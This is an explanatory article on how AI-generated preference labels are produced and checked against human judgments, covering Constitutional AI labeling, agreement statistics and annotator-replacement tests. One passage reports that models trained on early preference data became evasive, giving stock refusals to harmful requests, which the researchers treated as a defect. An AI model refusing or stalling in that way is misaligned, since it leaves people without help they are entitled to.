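# Checking AI-Generated Preference Labels Against Human Judgments

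## How AI preference labels are made and what they replace

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better by a stated standard. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers because people can usually pick the better of two answers even when nobody could write a formula for a good one. At first, people supplied the labels, and training on labels from people is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022, developers have handed much of this work to language models, called AI labelers, which compare the two answers using written instructions, or principles. Training on their labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

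One reason to replace human preference labels with AI labels is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labeling with a language model costs less than a tenth as much as labeling with people. Because the savings are worth little if the labels are wrong, researchers compare AI labels with human judgments of the same pairs. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the labels are made, how they are used in training, and which question the AI and the human each answered.

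### From a label to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, called the preference model or, in many papers, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single numerical score for the answer. In the last step, the first model writes answers to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLAIF uses the same three steps, except that an AI model supplies the preference labels instead of people.

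A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the labels to the scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, the preference model's predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. During training, the penalty on each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the preference model gave to the answer the labeler chose. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73% and 1.31 if it was 27%. Training over many thousands of pairs adjusts the scores to predict the labels as well as possible.

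Lambert points out in the book's chapter on preference data that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

The preference model learns the labelers' habits along with their judgment. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise does limited damage because errors in opposite directions largely cancel over a big dataset, but bias doesn't cancel. If an AI labeler leans a little toward longer answers every time, the preference model will give longer answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning will then push the trained model toward longer and longer answers. A modest error rate can therefore matter a good deal if the errors all lean the same way.

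### What the human labelers judged

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a human-labeled dataset that later studies reused, including Lee and colleagues'. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) describes the process. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, chatted with a language model, mostly one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker saw two possible answers and picked one.

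In the helpfulness version of the task, workers asked for advice, information or help with a piece of writing, and chose the answer that was "more helpful and honest". In the harmlessness version, they tried to provoke the model into bad behavior, which is known as red teaming, and chose the *more harmful* answer, so the other answer counted as the harmless one. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used the same method to train a preference model for harmlessness.

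Helpfulness in this data means how well an answer serves the person's request, and it includes honesty. In their instructions, Bai and colleagues warned workers that the model often made up websites and statistics, and told them not to reward it for doing so. Harmlessness means that an answer neither assists a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, nor uses toxic language. Beyond this guidance, the researchers deliberately left the meaning of both words to the workers' intuition. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgments would be as useful as a smaller set that they had controlled more closely.

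A preference model trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness labels did much worse than chance on the other kind, so the answer that won on helpfulness must often have lost on harmlessness. This is a good reason to check AI labels for the two standards separately.

### The AI labeling procedure of December 2022

Eight months later a largely overlapping Anthropic team replaced the crowdworkers in the harmlessness half of this scheme with a language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, called their set of principles a constitution. They produced each label in five steps:

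1. They took a conversation that ended in a message meant to draw out a harmful answer. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a language model generated another 140,335.
2. An assistant model wrote two answers. The researchers had already fine-tuned this model on answers that another model had criticized and rewritten to remove harmful content.
3. They drew one of 16 principles at random. One of the 16 is "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless."
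4. They gave the AI labeler, typically a model with no training beyond general text prediction, a multiple-choice question made up of the conversation, the principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The question closed with the words "The answer is:", and a few worked examples stood in front of it.
5. They read off the probabilities that the labeler gave to (A) and to (B) as the continuation, and rescaled the two so that they added up to 1.

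Suppose the labeler gives (A) a probability of 0.45 and (B) 0.15, with the remainder spread over other text. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. This pair is called a soft label; a hard label would record only that A won. When a preference model learns from soft labels, as Lee and colleagues describe, the penalty counts both outcomes, weighted 75% for A and 25% for B, and is smallest when the model's prediction for A is also 75%. By the formula above, this happens when A's score is about 1.1 points higher than B's; if the labeler's probabilities were nearly equal, the scores would be too.

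Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from hard ones. They suspected this was because the labeler's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that an answer it gave 75% was the better one about three times in four. They also tried having a labeler write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning usually committed it to one option, which drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers clamped them to between 40% and 60%, which preserved the labeler's choice but removed most of its confidence.

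The 16 principles overlap considerably. Most are differently worded instructions to choose the less harmful or more ethical answer. Some include a warning against preachy or accusatory answers, and one is an instruction to choose the answer that sounds more like a wise and peaceful person such as Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. The researchers described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc. They drew a principle separately for each comparison because this produced a more robust preference model than using the same one throughout.

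A model labeled one harmlessness comparison per prompt, for a total of 182,831. The team combined these with 135,296 human-labeled comparisons for helpfulness and trained a single preference model on both sets. AI labels made up about 57% of the combined data. They covered all of the harmlessness data and none of the helpfulness data, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a model can replace people in judging helpfulness. People still contributed to the harmlessness data by writing the principles, the worked examples and nearly a quarter of the prompts.

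Lee and colleagues at Google later extended AI labeling to helpfulness and to summaries. Their labeler chose between "1" and "2", which gave soft labels such as 0.6 and 0.4. They used a fixed introduction to the task instead of a randomly drawn principle, and in some versions it was as detailed as the instructions human raters usually get. Because a labeler may favor an answer just for its position, they also asked each question twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results.

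The details of the 2022 procedure are now outdated. According to Lambert, the labeler now more commonly explains its reasoning and then selects an answer. Developers still train with written principles. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer explanatory document, which Claude uses to produce training data that includes "rankings of possible responses".

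### Whose judgment serves as the reference

Checking an AI label means comparing it with a human judgment of the same pair, called the reference label. Four kinds of people can supply reference labels.

Crowdworkers are the usual source of human preference labels. Their views come closest to an ordinary user's, although they may not be typical of users. In the early phase of the April 2022 work, roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80% of the data, and Bai and colleagues vetted them for the quality of their writing but not their labels. Of the 115 workers in the general pool who answered a survey, 94 were white and none was under 25.

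Trained raters work from long instructions and usually do this for a living. Lambert describes how buyers and labeling firms agree on documents that detail many corner cases and priorities, and notes that professional workforces now generate the data for the most popular models. These raters are presumably more consistent with the instructions and less representative of people who have never seen them.

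Judging some pairs of answers takes expert knowledge. If two answers differ on a drug interaction or a point of contract law, a label from someone who can't spot the error is a poor reference for checking the AI's label. Lee and colleagues hold that human experts, trained to label by strict policies, should be the gold standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

The fourth source is the people who wrote the rules and know what they meant. Anthropic's researchers wrote and ranked 438 pairs, including 217 new ones that were deliberately harder, and used them to test whether a model could identify the better answer before relying on one for labels. But few people write the rules, and their labels record the developer's intention, which the public may not share.

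The choice among these sources can determine whether an AI labeler looks excellent or mediocre. In the April 2022 data, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of labels. An AI labeler that matched one group perfectly on those pairs would therefore have matched the other about 63% of the time.

### Matching preferences and applying a principle

Whether an AI label matches what people prefer and whether it applies the written principle correctly are separate questions. In RLHF, the preference model condenses human preferences. In the 2022 procedure, the harmlessness part of the preference model condenses what Bai and colleagues call "LM interpretations of a set of principles", where LM means language model. Those interpretations are not guaranteed to match human preferences.

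The answer that best fits a labeling principle can differ from the one most people prefer. Suppose a novelist asks what happens to a human body in the first three days after death. Answer A describes the stages plainly and accurately. Answer B offers two gentle sentences about the body slowly changing and leaves out everything physical. If the principle is to choose the answer more suitable for a young child, B is better, even though most adults would choose A if simply asked which answer they prefer.

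If the AI labeler picks B, it has applied the principle correctly but failed to match people's preference. A better labeler would make the same choice, because the fault lies in the principle or in using it for a novelist's question. If the labeler picks A, it agrees with people but has misapplied the principle. A study that measures only agreement with human preferences would count this as a success, even though the same misreading might do real damage in a conversation with an actual child. Testing agreement with preferences also requires reference labels from people who judge without seeing the principle, while testing correct application requires labels from people who know the principle well and set their own taste aside.

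Anthropic's preference data from the April 2022 period favored evasive answers to harmful requests, such as stock replies like "I can't answer that", and models trained on the data became evasive. Bai and colleagues regarded this as a defect, and told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer a thoughtful answer over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. An AI labeler that agreed perfectly with the older human labels would have brought the evasiveness back.

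Because the principle is drawn at random, the same pair can get different labels. The novelist's pair should go to B under the child-friendly principle, but it should probably go to A under the principle about the most helpful, honest and harmless response. The preference model averages over such differences across thousands of pairs, but anyone who compares single labels with human choices has to know which principle the labeler was given.

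## How agreement is measured

Once researchers have an AI label and a reference label for the same pairs of answers, they can count how often the two match:

agreement rate = pairs with the same label / all pairs compared

An AI labeler that picks the same answer as a crowdworker in 140 of 200 pairs has an agreement rate of 70%. This rate is hard to interpret by itself because two labelers sometimes match by chance, and when they differ, the crowdworker may be wrong.

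### Agreement beyond luck

Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for luck, compares two labelers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the agreement rate, and p_e is the rate the two labelers would reach if each assigned labels at their usual frequencies without reading the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

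If researchers randomize the order of the two answers in each pair, each labeler picks the first answer about half the time. By chance, both would pick the first answer in a quarter of the pairs and the second in another quarter, so p_e is 50%. An agreement rate of 70% then gives a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

Harmlessness data can be much more lopsided, especially when labelers mark single answers as harmful or harmless instead of comparing two. Suppose people mark 95% of a set of answers harmless, and an AI labeler marks all of them harmless. The agreement rate is 95%, but p_e is also 1 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 95%, so kappa is 0. Calculating a separate agreement rate for each human label, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does, also shows that the AI labeler misses every harmful answer. Its agreement rate is 100% on the answers people marked harmless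 and 0% on those they marked harmful.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is much more common than the other. If two labelers each mark 5% of answers harmful, p_e is 90.5%. An agreement rate of 94% then gives a kappa of 0.37, and a rate of 92% gives 0.16. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tested a system for extracting the reasoning in court judgments, encountered it when nearly all of its ratings fell into one category. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, advise researchers to use chance-corrected scores instead of percentages. For safety labels it seems wiser to report both, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, because a low kappa with high raw agreement may only mean that one label dominates.

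The agreement rate can be much higher than kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 AI labelers with the reference labels on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that people had judged side by side. The best labeler, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an agreement rate of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. Across all 21 models, the agreement rate was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa (with kappa read as a percentage). On another benchmark, RewardBench, the average gap was only 10 points, so the same agreement rate can correspond to quite different kappas on different benchmarks. The paper attributes the MT-Bench gap to balanced labels, but balanced labels would make the gap smaller. They would give a chance agreement of 50% when there are two options, whereas Gemini's figures imply about 69%.

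Cohen's kappa handles two labelers at a time. Preference data often comes from a pool of workers who each label a different handful of pairs, and for such data Kraus and Kroll recommend Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. In a balanced two-way choice with 70% agreement, D_o is 0.30 and D_e is 0.50, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40, the same as kappa. Alpha can also handle graded labels. On a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", researchers can count a one-step difference as a small disagreement and a four-step difference as a large one.

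Different chance corrections can move agreement scores in opposite directions on the same data. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four AI systems looked for debt thresholds in companies' annual reports. Changing the rule for which documents counted raised Cohen's kappa for all six pairs of systems but lowered Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected coefficient, for all six. The changes were at most 0.016, but a claim that one labeler is slightly better than another could easily depend on a difference of that size.

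### How noisy raters cap the score

Because the people who supply reference labels make mistakes, even a perfect AI labeler would not match them every time. With a few assumptions, human-human agreement reveals how low the cap is. Suppose every pair has one truly better answer, two raters are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree on 63% of pairs, then

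a² + (1 − a)² = 0.63

and a is about 0.755. A labeler that never made a mistake would match one of these raters only when the rater was right, which is 75.5% of the time.

Now take an AI labeler that matches one of them 70% of the time. If it is right with probability b, then

0.755b + 0.245(1 − b) = 0.70

and b is about 0.89. A score that looks mediocre belongs, on these assumptions, to a labeler that is right more often than the people who supplied the reference. Both equations are cases of a single rule, which holds for any two labelers with accuracies a and b:

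2 × agreement rate − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The 63% figure comes from Anthropic in April 2022, when Bai and colleagues measured agreement between researchers and crowdworkers on about 320 examples. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports it as the rate among Anthropic's annotators. This mistake changes the calculation because researchers and crowdworkers differ in accuracy, and one agreement rate isn't enough to work out both accuracies.

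Suppose the researchers were right 85% of the time. The rule then implies that the crowdworkers were right about 69% of the time. A perfect labeler would agree with the researchers on 85% of pairs and with the crowdworkers on about 69%. An AI labeler that agreed with the researchers on 70% of pairs would be right about 79% of the time. One that agreed with the crowdworkers on 70% of pairs would slightly exceed the perfect labeler's rate, which could happen only through luck in the sample or by sharing some of the crowdworkers' mistakes.

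The 63% is also imprecise, because with 320 examples the 95% margin of error is about five points either way. Two equally accurate raters would then each be right anywhere between 70% and 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues suspected the sample was poor, since their preference model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

OpenAI's InstructGPT work fits the equal-raters calculation better because it compared raters who did the same job. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the contractors who labeled the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group whose labels were not used in training agreed 77.3% of the time. The table applies the calculation to each figure.

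| Raters | Human-human agreement | Implied accuracy of each rater (also a perfect labeler's score) | Implied accuracy of an AI labeler with 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal raters, using the 63% figure | 63% | 75.5% | 89% |
| InstructGPT training labelers | 72.6% | 84% | 80% |
| InstructGPT separate group | 77.3% | 87% | 77% |

The same 70% agreement rate can therefore come from a labeler that is better than its human raters or from one that is clearly worse. Readers cannot tell which unless the study also reports the human-human agreement rate for the same pairs.

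The cap applies to a single person's label, and combining several people's labels raises it. If independent raters are each right 75.5% of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 85% of the time, and a vote of five about 90%. This is how a model can agree with people better than they agree with each other. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 chatbot answers for how well they supported the user's own control over decisions, with about five ratings per answer. OpenAI's o3 matched the average human rating with an alpha of 0.58, while individual workers matched the average of the other workers with an alpha of 0.32. A similar effect may explain why, in the April 2022 work, the preference model scored 86% on a set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, while people averaged 75%, although the model had learned from crowdworkers' labels.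 Training on many labels probably averaged out many of the workers' independent mistakes.

### Shared errors and divided opinion

If the AI labeler and the people make the same mistakes, averaging doesn't help and the calculation above no longer holds. Suppose that in 10% of pairs the worse answer is so fluent that every rater and the AI labeler choose it, and that on the other 90% their errors are independent. Two human raters still agree 63% of the time overall, and the AI labeler still agrees with each of them 70% of the time. The equal-raters formula again estimates accuracy at 75.5% for the people and 89% for the labeler, but the real figures are 64% and 81%. A perfect labeler, which would always choose the better answer, would match a human rater on only 64% of pairs, six points below the flawed labeler.

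In Anthropic's data, Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers, despite their instructions, often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. An AI labeler that can't open links could easily make the same mistake, and each match would raise its agreement rate with the human labels.

Adding more labelers doesn't reveal an error they all share. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* explains that when every labeler gives the same wrong label, the record looks identical to one in which that label is correct. Neither kappa nor a statistical model that estimates each labeler's accuracy from patterns of agreement can distinguish the two cases. The authors fitted such a model to their four systems. When all four found no debt threshold in a report, the model put the chance that there was one below 1 in 10,000, but that estimate depends on the systems not sharing a blind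 spot. Finding shared errors requires evidence from outside the labels, such as whether a link works.

The assumption that each pair has one better answer can fail too. Suppose no answer is truly better, but in every pair 75.5% of people prefer the same one. Two people chosen at random would still agree 63% of the time, as before, but the 75.5% is now the size of the majority rather than a rater's accuracy, and the "perfect" labeler is one that always sides with the majority. Kraus and Kroll distinguish between *noise*, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and *signal*, which comes from real differences in experience and belief. An agreement rate doesn't separate the two, so researchers have to look into why people disagreed before they treat the minority as mistaken.

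### Which pairs stay in the count

Researchers can raise an AI labeler's agreement rate by leaving out difficult pairs, without changing the labeler itself. For example, if the labeler matches a person on 90% of 60 clear-cut pairs and 55% of 40 close ones, it matches on 54 + 22 = 76 of the 100 pairs, or 76%. Without the close pairs, the rate is 90%.

Bai and colleagues filtered their data for training in roughly this way. Their crowdworkers marked how strongly they preferred an answer, and the team kept only comparisons with a preference stronger than the weakest option, so the data contains no ties. Any later study that checks AI labels against this dataset also uses only the filtered comparisons. Ties matter even more when researchers keep them as a third label. If people call 20% of pairs a tie and the AI labeler must always choose a winner, its score can't go above 80%. Dropping the ties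 raises that limit to 100%.

Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agreed has a larger effect. Three independent raters who are each right 75.5% of the time give the same label on about 45% of pairs, and that label is correct 97% of the time. The AI labeler from the earlier example, which is 89% accurate and agrees with a single rater 70% of the time, would match the unanimous labels about 87% of the time. In practice the increase would probably be larger, because unanimous pairs also tend to be easy.

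Filtering this way removes many wrong reference labels. But the AI labeler will also label close pairs, and its score on unanimous pairs gives little idea of how well it will do on those. Readers need to know what share of the pairs the researchers dropped. Pairs also tend to get harder as models improve. When Bai and colleagues restricted their test to pairs in which both answers scored well, the preference model's accuracy fell.

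Strict instructions can also inflate agreement between human raters. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. Their raters agreed with each other very well, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

### Whether the confidence is right

Agreement rates depend only on which answer a soft label gives the higher probability. If two labelers chose the same answers on every pair, one with 70% confidence and the other with 99%, their agreement rates with people would be identical, but their labels would have quite different effects in training. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a soft label of 0.70 trains the preference model toward a score gap of about 0.85 points, and one of 0.99 trains it toward a gap of about 4.6.

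To check whether a labeler is calibrated, researchers sort its soft labels into bins, such as all those that give answer A a probability between 60% and 80%. They then compare the average stated probability in each bin with how often A was the better answer. Where opinion is divided, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead defines the correct probability as the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer the answer. If people split 60 to 40, the ideal label is 0.60, and a label of 0.99 is an error even though it favors the majority's choice.

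The method used to obtain a probability greatly affects its accuracy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested two methods on 490 pairs. One used the probabilities the model assigned to each possible label, as in the December 2022 procedure, and the other asked the model to write a probability. When the first method gave answer A less than a 20% chance of winning, the average estimate was 3%, but A won 31% of the time. Written probabilities in the same range averaged 17%, and A won 12% of the time. The average error was 0.27 for the first method and 0.12 for the second. The written probabilities were still inaccurate in places, and answers given about a 69% chance won only 46% of the time.

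Anthropic's 2022 labeler seemed better calibrated, perhaps partly because it typically had no training beyond text prediction.

Researchers can also correct a labeler's confidence afterwards. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) had an AI labeler score both answers, then used human comparisons to find the factor that best turned the gap between the scores into a probability of matching the human choice. These probabilities were approximately calibrated for most of the labelers tested. The paper fitted the factor only on pairs where people had picked a winner but also applied it to near-ties, where the data offered less support. It also found that in 11.6% of the pairs where the AI labeler named a winner, the labeler had given that answer the lower score.

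A preference model needs the same check because its scores become the reward in training. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness labels were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. These results apply to answers like those in the training data. The scores became unreliable once reinforcement learning had pushed them much higher.

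### A test that leaves out one rater

None of these measures settles whether a model may take a person's place, because there is no agreed pass mark. A kappa of 0.4 might be excellent on one task and poor on another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed letting the human raters set the standard. Their test asks whether the model matches the group at least about as well as one of its own members does:

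1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels the same items.
2. The researchers set one rater aside. For each item, they work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the absent rater.
3. They record two win indicators. The model's indicator is 1 if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and 0 otherwise. The rater's indicator is 1 if the rater's share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both are 1.
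4. They average each indicator over all items. The model beats this rater if its average is significantly higher than the rater's average minus a margin.
5. They repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests at once. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters, a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose two raters choose answer A, a third chooses B, and the model chooses A. When the third rater is set aside, the model matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the model wins. When either of the first two is set aside, that rater and the model each match one of the two remaining raters, so both indicators are 1.

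The margin is larger when human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. With a margin of 0.1, a model that averages 0.75 can still beat a crowdworker who averages 0.80 if there is enough data to show that the true gap is below 0.1.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, which is the closest to preference labeling because it is the only one in which raters chose between two chatbots' conversations. With the standard prompt, none of the six models beat any of the three experts, even with the most generous margin. The agreement rates alone would have suggested a different result, since GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label 68% of the time and the experts matched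 each other 66% of the time. The failure may be partly due to thin data, because the average item had only about two raters and setting one aside often left a single person for comparison. The models are also two generations old.

A researcher could make a model pass the test by choosing careless human raters to compare it against. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the test to report who the raters were and how well they agreed with each other.

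### A test that swaps one label

The leave-one-out test needs raters who each label many of the same items, and crowdsourced preference data often has none. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, designed a version that never uses the raters' identities. In each round, the researchers draw items at random, with repeats allowed, and draw three human labels for each. They then make a copy of this panel in which the AI label replaces one of the three, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both versions. If R_h is the alpha of the all-human panel and R_m that of the mixed panel, the model comes out ahead in that round when

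R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

The second term, the margin, allows the swap to increase disagreement by up to a tenth, so it is wider on tasks where people disagree more. The model passes if it wins at least 95% of 300 rounds.

To choose the factor of 0.1, the researchers ran simulations in which they knew the true label. With 200 items and four possible labels, 98% of the models that were more accurate than the human raters passed, as did about 1% of those that were less accurate. With two possible labels, as in a preference comparison, 82% of the more accurate models passed, so a model that labels preferences well is more likely to fail for lack of data.

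Omar and colleagues then tested 18 recent models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 combinations of model and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, the model passed in 71 of them (35%). When each model used whichever prompt suited it best, the number rose to 95 (47%). The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on one collection of restaurant reviews, while none passed with the standard prompt on four other datasets.

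MultiPref is one of two text datasets that bear directly on helpfulness and harmlessness. People compared two answers on a five-point scale, and alpha among them was 0.28. The margin was therefore about 0.07, so a mixed panel needed an alpha above roughly 0.21 to pass. With the standard prompt, Google's three Gemini models kept alpha at 0.28 or raised it, to as much as 0.33. The other eight models lowered it, and three of them failed, with alphas between 0.12 and 0.19.

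The models did worse on the safety dataset, DICES-350, which consists of 350 chatbot conversations, each labeled for safety by the same 123 people, with an alpha of 0.20. With the standard prompt, ten of the eleven models lowered that figure by between 0.04 and 0.14. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model. With their best prompts, four models passed: Gemma-3-12B, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two datasets with different people and different scales are not enough to conclude that models judge safety worse than helpfulness. The results also depended heavily on the test used. On the same safety data, nine of the eleven models passed the leave-one-out test, but only two passed a third test, which fails models that differ from the human raters in either direction, even if they make the panel more consistent.

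Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other, because the margin is so wide that random labels can pass. In simulations where human alpha was below 0.05, a model that labeled at random passed 62% to 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, which corresponds to 60% agreement in a balanced two-way choice. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, including images, speech and video, fell below this threshold. Anthropic's 63% would be just above it.

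A model can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of raters while misrepresenting a smaller one. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of two groups with different views. Models that followed the larger group usually passed, and when that group dominated the pool, models that followed the smaller one rarely did, however accurately they represented it. The researchers then divided the DICES-350 raters into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race, and ran the test within each. Of the four models that had passed on the whole pool, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others. All of these failures were narrow, and a model that takes 13 tests is more likely to fail at least one by chance, but three of the four models failed in the same group despite passing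 on the whole pool.

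## Side-by-side comparisons of AI and human labels

When people and a model label the same items, their labels match anywhere from under 50% to over 95% of the time. Model quality explains only part of this range. Much also depends on who the people were and how the researchers picked the items. Both choices affect the common finding that models label harmlessness more reliably than helpfulness.

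### Anthropic's tests in 2022

Before letting a model label harmlessness in December 2022, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 pairs of answers that researchers had written and ranked. The older 221 pairs had become too easy, because models chose the researchers' preferred answer well over 90% of the time. Most of the newer, harder pairs involve subtle questions of harm. In some, the worse answer is evasive and the better one is harmless and helpful. On all 438 pairs, the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that still larger models would match them.

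Pairs written to illustrate a difference tend to raise agreement, because the writer makes sure the difference is there, while two answers sampled from a model may be almost equally good. Adding harder pairs lowers agreement again, by an amount that depends on how hard the writers make them. The score is useful for comparing models on the same questions, but it doesn't show how often a model will be right on the pairs it labels for training. The ranking is also one group's opinion, and because a single score covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the test can't show which of these qualities models judge best.

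Another test used 254 red-teaming conversations. The crowdworker who had tried to provoke the model and an independent reviewer had each scored the conversation for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Bai and colleagues included a conversation only if both people gave it the lowest score or both gave it the highest, and they balanced the two groups. They then asked models whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically.

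This selection removes every borderline conversation and every disagreement between the two raters. Human-human agreement is therefore 100% by construction, and the model only has to tell the best behavior from the worst. When labeling for training, an AI labeler will usually compare two answers that are much closer in quality.

### Crowdworkers' choices on random pairs

Lee and colleagues used pairs from existing datasets rather than pairs written for a test. They drew a random 10% of the training pairs in each of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and a random 15% of OpenAI's summary comparisons, which left 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task. Google's PaLM 2 Large labeled them under ten or eleven different prompts. The best prompt for each task matched the human labels on 69.1% of helpfulness pairs, 72.1% of harmlessness pairs and 78.0% of summary pairs. With the plainest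 prompt, the rates for helpfulness and harmlessness were 67.8% and 69.4%, a gap small enough to be chance even in samples of this size.

The summaries had an advantage because, for that task alone, the researchers kept only comparisons in which the rater had been highly confident. They compared the labeler's 78% agreement with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of this dataset, and concluded that the labeler did well in absolute terms. But the estimate apparently covers the dataset without the confidence filter, and people would probably agree more often on the confident comparisons too, so the result doesn't show that the labeler agrees with people more often than they agree with each other.

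For the two dialogue tasks, Lee and colleagues also trained small preference models on the crowdworkers' labels and tested them on held-out human labels. These models matched 76.0% of the helpfulness labels and 72.1% of the harmlessness labels, so the crowdworkers' labels are at least that predictable. The AI labeler scored about seven points lower than these models on helpfulness and about the same on harmlessness. The gap may have been smaller on harmlessness partly because those labels were harder for any model to predict.

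### The same students judging both standards

For *RMB*, a benchmark for preference models, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had the same kind of rater judge both standards. They took requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had 14 models answer them. GPT-4 listed up to five features that a good answer to each request should have, then scored every answer from 1 to 5 according to how many of them it had. Two answers to the same request formed a pair if their scores differed, and the AI label favored the answer with the higher score. The researchers excluded pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more to keep the benchmark difficult.

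To check the labels, three students compared 200 randomly drawn pairs from RMB and from the older benchmark RewardBench, and they could not declare ties. On RMB's pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the students 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. The difference between these two rates could easily be chance, given so few pairs.

The students agreed with each other 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. GPT-4 matched the students more often than they matched each other on helpfulness, but less often on harmlessness. The comparison is rough because Zhou and colleagues give one human rate per standard, not a separate rate for each benchmark. Averaged over both benchmarks, GPT-4's rate is still higher than the human rate on helpfulness (about 75% against 70%) and lower on harmlessness (about 84% against 86%).

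Two design choices probably raised GPT-4's agreement with the students. The study didn't pair answers that GPT-4 scored equally, which removed many close comparisons. The students also read GPT-4's list of features, along with five more from Claude 3 Opus, and chose the five they thought most important before picking an answer, so their judgments weren't independent of the models.

On RewardBench's pairs, the same AI labeler had a similar rate for helpfulness, 74.8%, but its rate for harmlessness was 89.1%, 11 points higher than on RMB. The increase came from the different items. RewardBench's harmlessness pairs each pair a refusal with a harmful answer, while RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless and one handles the request better, for example by showing concern for someone who mentions self-harm.

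The paper's highest agreement rates come from another sample, in which Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where all three students chose the same answer. GPT-4 matched the students on 84.71% of helpfulness pairs and 97.57% of harmlessness pairs in this sample. On random pairs, its agreement on harmlessness was almost 20 points lower, so a reader who saw only the 97.57% figure would overestimate how well GPT-4 labels harmlessness.

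The 13-point lead for harmlessness also depends on the labeler. When Claude 3 Opus scored the same unanimous pairs by the same method, it matched 85.35% on helpfulness and 87.10% on harmlessness, a gap of only 1.75 points. Its helpfulness rate was about the same as GPT-4's.

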